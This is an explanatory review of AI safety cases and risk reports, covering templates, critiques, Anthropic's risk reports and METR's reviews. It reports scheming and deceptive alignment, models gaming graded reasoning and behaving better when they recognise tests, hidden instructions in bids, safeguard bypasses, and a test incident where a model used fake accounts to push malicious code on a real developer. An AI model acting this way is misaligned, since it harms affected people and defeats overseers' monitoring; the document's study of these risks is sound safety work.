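Lee and colleagues apply the marginal-risk pattern to a pilot system for evaluating tenders, which are companies' bids for public contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently and resolve differences through discussion or with a third person. The pilot replaces one of the two with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which receives the bid and the scoring criteria. The developers did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

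No bid has a definitively correct score, so the claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. The researchers tested both processes on 200 synthetic bids. Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two people, both under the 5% limit the researchers had set. They conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI reviewer, with continued monitoring.

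The results support the narrower conclusion that replacing one reviewer did not noticeably increase disagreement on these artificial bids. The researchers say they also measured fairness and the quality of the written justifications, but they report figures only for inconsistency. Consistency is a poor substitute for either; for example, two reviewers who share a prejudice against small companies can agree and still be unfair.

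The paper is also inconsistent about what the 5% limit applies to. It first gives Δ as the difference between the two processes, −0.2 percentage points, and later as the new process's own inconsistency, 2.8%. If the limit applies to the difference, the AI could raise inconsistency from 3% to 8% and still pass. If it applies to the new process's own inconsistency, that could reach 5%, two-thirds above the human rate, which is hard to reconcile with a claim to be "at least as" reliable.

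The evaluation did not cover real bids, where bidders have money at stake and might hide instructions to the AI in their documents. It also did not cover what happens when OpenAI changes the model, or whether the remaining human reviewer gradually starts to defer to the AI. Lee and colleagues describe changes by outside suppliers as a major difficulty for AI safety cases and have a pattern for them, but the case study uses only one of their four patterns, and not that one. The case study shows that a team can fill in the pattern it uses for a realistic system, and that doing so exposes choices such as the comparator and the limit to criticism.

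### York's whole-system argument

Researchers at the University of York start from the system and the people it affects. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), call their argument balanced, integrated and grounded. It balances safety against other ethical concerns, integrates social and technical evidence, and is grounded in established safety practice. It has four modules:

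- an ethics argument for the whole deployment
- a safety argument for each system, based on York's SACE method
- an argument for each model with a specific purpose, based on AMLAS
- an argument for each general-purpose model

#### Who benefits and who bears the risk

The ethics module draws on four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Transparency supports all four. Its main claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Developers also have to show that no group bears the risk without sharing in the benefits.

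For the hospital letters in the previous section, this would mean asking who benefits and who bears the risk, which an overall error rate doesn't show. Doctors gain time from the tool, while any additional errors harm patients. If patients who speak little English receive worse letters, they may bear most of the risk. The hospital could then improve these patients' letters or have doctors write them. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning such principles into requirements, so two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a distribution of benefits and risks is fair.

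#### Connecting a hazard to the model

The system module covers the context in which people will use the AI, including how they work in practice. In intensive care, for example, nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug by infusion, but in an emergency they may have to start without one. An AI system that required an electronic prescription would follow the official procedure but could delay treatment.

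The authors' example of sepsis treatment shows how a hazard at this level can change a model's training. A model learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden changes in dose can harm patients, so the researchers counted changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. They then removed one input, added the relative change in dose as another, and added a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises in training:

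penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

A change of 0.5 adds no penalty, while a change of 1.25 adds a penalty of 0.5λ. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the model's other objectives.

| Source of the doses | Large changes among 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

The modified model still made large changes almost three times as often as doctors did, and the comparison does not show whether patients would have recovered better. But a reviewer can trace the clinical hazard to a line in the training code and a measured result. A hospital that buys access to a general-purpose language model usually can't add such a penalty, so it has to control the hazard elsewhere in the system.

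#### The general-purpose module

Habli and colleagues adapt four argument types from 2024 to general-purpose models. For each dangerous capability, developers argue either that the model can't use it to cause an unacceptable outcome, or that controls, trustworthy behaviour or credible AI advisers reduce the risk. Harm also depends on a user's intentions and resources, so part of the safety case has to concern society rather than the model.

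This module is the least developed of the four. Its only worked example is an evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American AI safety institutes, which found that attackers could bypass the model's safeguards and get help with potentially harmful requests. This evidence counts against relying on the safeguards, and Habli and colleagues conclude that developers need further protection outside the model. They also say that arguments of this kind have not yet had independent scrutiny.

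### Four templates and a new version of the model

| | 2021 templates for autonomous systems | Goemans and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Habli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the claim | A vehicle or other autonomous system | A model's inability to enable serious cyberattacks | Any AI system, with the type of claim left to the developer | A whole deployment, including its fairness |
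| Role of context | Defines the requirements and hazards | Enters through attackers, targets and access to the model | Enters as a condition or comparator in the claim | Shapes the ethics and system modules, less so the general-purpose one |
| Main evidence | Hazard analysis, trials and expert review | Capability tests | Seven families, with comparative tests in the case study | Hazard analysis, data checks, model tests and stakeholders' views |
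| Handling of updates | A separate template for changes | Monitoring, a revision procedure and emergency withdrawal | A pattern that compares versions | A living safety case that developers revise as evidence changes |

The differences between these templates matter most when a system changes. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's language model replaces it with a more capable version. Under the cyber template, the supplier would repeat its capability tests, which provide no evidence about discharge letters. Under CSIRO's pattern for continuous change, the hospital would compare letters from both versions. This could catch new omissions but would not show whether the new version is better at helping hackers.

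York's argument has a place for both kinds of evidence, but the hospital would need to get one of them from the supplier. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found the same problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which considers a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They conclude that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model, which the customers could build into their own safety cases, and that frontier developers do not currently provide one.

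## Do safety cases for general-purpose AI justify confidence?

At present, a safety case can justify confidence in a frontier model mainly when the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Independent reviewers who examined Anthropic's argument about its own models in October 2026 agreed that the risk was low, but mainly for that reason. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and alignment training. Safety engineers make a more basic criticism, that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method.

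### A borrowed name

Feakins and colleagues base this complaint on 13 research documents and company policies about safety cases for frontier AI. Their main objection is that developers start the safety argument too late. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focus on decisions to deploy a model. The developer trains the model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing unacceptable. In older industries, engineers are supposed to start the argument during design, when it can still change what they build.

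Some safety measures are available only early in development. If a developer finds that its finished model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still filter the model's answers and train it to refuse, but it would have had to remove the relevant material from the data before training. Feakins and colleagues also mention models that reason in a form people can't read. Many models work through a problem in written text before they answer, and monitors can check that text. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers might perform better but would be harder to monitor, so managers should consider the risk before anyone builds it.

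Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only once it could do that much harm. In ordinary safety engineering, a worn brake is a hazard before it has hurt anyone. A developer can reasonably limit a safety case to catastrophes, but may then overlook the smaller failures that precede them.

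Other criticisms concern particular papers. In the cyber template, a claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, implies that arguments about a company's training and culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite may be true, because a careful organisation is more necessary when developers don't fully understand the powerful model they are building.

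Early papers justified safety cases for frontier AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is irrelevant if developers leave out the methods those industries used. Their reasoning is sound, but even if a developer copied the methods faithfully, the record would offer only modest reassurance, because there is little direct evidence that the methods prevent accidents.

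### A worked case for two hazards

As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues outline an argument in Goal Structuring Notation whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They examine two of the many events that could make this claim false. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want while having different goals that it may act on later. The other involves a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

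For each hazard, the developer must show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards. Controls like these would fit the structure:

| Stage | CBRN capabilities | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Remove dangerous material from the training data | Train the model to follow written rules against deception |
| Deployment | Use classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests | Audit the model for deceptive behaviour |
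| After deployment | Look for new ways round the classifiers | Monitor the model's actions for signs of deception |

The developer assesses what risk remains after each safety measure. Feakins and colleagues apply this process to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model acquires the dangerous knowledge from its training data, which are too large to clean completely, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still succeed, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A designated "risk owner" then either accepts the remaining risk or spends more to reduce it. The risk owner also has to accept side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more because of the human feedback.

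Such a record would help later reviewers. If someone found a way around the refusals, reviewers could see that the developer had relied on refusals because it could not clean the data. But the published case is only an outline that gives no figure for the remaining risk, and controlling two hazards can't establish a claim about every kind of catastrophe.

Deceptive alignment is also difficult to assess at any stage, so starting the safety case earlier does not solve the problem. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers do not share, from over 10% to under 1%. The researchers had to measure this by testing the trained model, and the measured rate could also have fallen if training had taught the model to recognise the tests.

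Feakins and colleagues also have no satisfactory way to handle extreme harms. If engineers treat human extinction as infinitely severe, even a tiny chance of it produces an infinite risk. They suggest the British principle of making risk as low as reasonably practicable. But that principle weighs risk against cost, and any finite cost would be justified to reduce an infinite risk, so someone would first have to put a finite value on the harm.

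### Why so much evidence comes from tests

Researchers on frontier safety cases have good reason to concentrate on the finished model. A language model's ability to break into computers develops during training without anyone designing it, and the developer discovers it afterwards. An engineer can calculate a vehicle's stopping distance from drawings, but no record of careful training decisions can establish whether a model can write a working cyberattack. Even a developer that removes dangerous material from the training data must test whether the model can work out the missing information from what is left.

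The researchers also consider earlier stages. Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues discuss steps developers can take before deployment, and Buhl and colleagues briefly cover the whole life of a system. Because Feakins and colleagues acknowledge all this, much of their disagreement with the other researchers is about emphasis.

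The emphasis on public release is harder to defend, because companies use new models themselves before releasing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that misaligned models are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through use inside the company. If that is right, a safety case that starts at public release comes after the more dangerous use has begun.

### Arguing for safety or collecting evidence

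Ryan Greenblatt objects to writing an argument for safety, or at least to making it the main document. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he predicts that researchers will reason less well if their task is to argue that a model is safe. Leveson made a similar objection to safety cases in older industries. Greenblatt thinks the incentives in AI make this problem worse, because a company that failed to write a good safety case probably wouldn't stop, and would want the document to make the company look good.

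He would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence for and against danger. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It would not have to estimate the overall risk. Independent experts would read the confidential version and state publicly whether the company had removed anything important.

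Greenblatt also considers a good counterargument. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and a company can choose not to look for it. Missing evidence counts against the developer in a safety case, but readers of a risk report could mistake it for an absence of danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but he expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that pointing this out would make anyone act. As a compromise, he suggests including a safety case in the risk report and having reviewers criticise it there.

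One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that a different title would make researchers franker about extreme dangers. Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing a bad safety case, written at the end to confirm a decision, whereas a proper one collects evidence of risk throughout development. Both replies are partly persuasive. The pressure on the writers comes mainly from the company's interest in releasing the model, which a new title would not change. The compromise seems better than either document alone because it keeps the burden of proof on the developer and gives someone else the job of finding faults.

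### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has tried something close to this compromise. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. The company published the pilot as practice for possible future obligations under its policy. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

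Anthropic supports that rating with eight claims, which are roughly these:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely.
4. Severe undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain situations should cause little harm.
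5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment limited to certain situations.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive, undiscovered misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could arise.
8. Misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model poses a low risk.

This is a structured argument, but the report differs from a full safety case in several ways.

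| | Full safety case | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One system in a stated context | The company's models, over a period of months |
| Conclusion | The system is acceptably safe | The level of risk |
| Timing | From design to retirement | At intervals, including after models are in use |
| If the argument fails | The developer must treat the system as unsafe | The company reports more risk or uncertainty |

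The report also contains evidence against the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz picks out several disclosures, including one case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. A model can respond by learning to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the text less useful to monitors. Tests of the finished model might not reveal this problem, so the disclosure supports the demand by Feakins and colleagues for evidence from development. An eleven-month gap in Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers, which the company had not noticed earlier, also supports that demand.

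The eight claims express probabilities in words that could stand for a range of numbers. Suppose pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", meaning 2%, and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to contain it, meaning 60%. The chance that a model is pervasively misaligned and safeguards fail to contain it is then 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. If the same words mean 5% and 55%, it is 2.25%. Either figure would be an alarming probability of catastrophe unless the model also lacked the ability to cause one.

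#### The review of October 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

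They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which makes a reassuring result much weaker evidence. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of high risk at 20%. If the methods rate 95% of low-risk models "low" but also 60% of high-risk ones, a "low" rating reduces the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If the methods rated just 10% of high-risk models "low", the estimate would fall to about 3%.

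The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. An outsider who read only the published argument would therefore have trusted it too much. Even the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

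### When the tests run out

A low rating that depends on limited capability is an inability argument, and evaluators are finding such arguments harder to support. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

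By September, the assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, relied even more on the company's own information. METR (2026) based it mainly on background trends and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few of its own tests, over ten working days. An evaluator in this position can check whether the company's account is consistent, but it can't replace that account with its own measurements.

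Anthropic's claims about automated research and development (R&D) show how quickly the margin can shrink. In its February report, the company rated the risk of catastrophe from such automation as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. After the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is of little use if the company and its reviewers cannot agree whether it has been crossed.

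METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are now improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A safety margin that would have lasted a year at the earlier pace would now last about six months. When it runs out, the developer has to rely on safeguards and the model's good behaviour, which are the parts of Anthropic's argument that the October reviewers found least persuasive.

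Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. But reviewers' access has improved. According to Akinai's *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access* (2026, in Japanese), six people from METR can now use the company's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses. It can still redact confidential material, though METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so.

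In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR doubts that checking companies' safety cases should be the priority. She considers most of the companies' claims about losing control of AI too general to verify or disprove, and wants outside researchers to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Her criticism applies to a claim such as "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which almost no observation could refute. But someone would still have to explain what the new evidence shows as a whole, and that explanation would in effect be a safety case.

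### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car on a test track, an AI model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. This undermines the usual statistics. By the 3/n rule, 300 tests without a failure put the upper bound on a model's rate of misbehaviour at 1%. If the model recognises 270 of those tests and always behaves well in them, only the other 30 provide evidence, which raises the upper bound to 10%, and the evaluators usually don't know which 30 those are.

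A cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute shows how this complicates the evidence. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code.

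Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers repeated the scenario, but they also more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. If training explains it, the newer models should also behave better in real use, but they may not if the cause is test awareness. The test results alone fit both explanations, so a developer could not use them to show that its correction had worked.

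METR (2026) had raised the problem before this incident. In March 2026, test awareness was its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In the limitations of the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than it believes. This weakness could affect several claims at once. Anthropic's case against undiscovered misalignment draws on both experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. If the earlier models also recognised their tests, both sources could be wrong for the same reason.

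Records of real use are less affected than test results by a model's ability to recognise tests, because the model can't assume that every task is one. But a model may behave well until it has an unusual opportunity to misbehave, and monitors may miss what it does then. A developer can also examine the model's internal workings or review how it was trained. None of these sources is conclusive, but a safety case that combined them would not depend entirely on whether the model had recognised the tests.

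### What companies and the EU require

Company policies do not reliably lead to a decision to stop when a safety case is weak. Feakins and colleagues note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their company-wide safety frameworks for managing risk. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a criticism by safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

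Flexibility is reasonable when the science is changing, but it removes much of the reason for placing the burden of proof on the developer. A company can also change its criteria between reports. Anthropic's August report describes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers who compare two ratings therefore have to check whether the models, the thresholds, or both have changed.

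The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a safety case. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the version published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

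Those conditions work partly like a taxi's ODD, because they mark where the argument's evidence stops applying. However, outside researchers will not normally see the full report. The October review suggests that a substantial increase in what Anthropic's models can do is one condition the company should certainly include.
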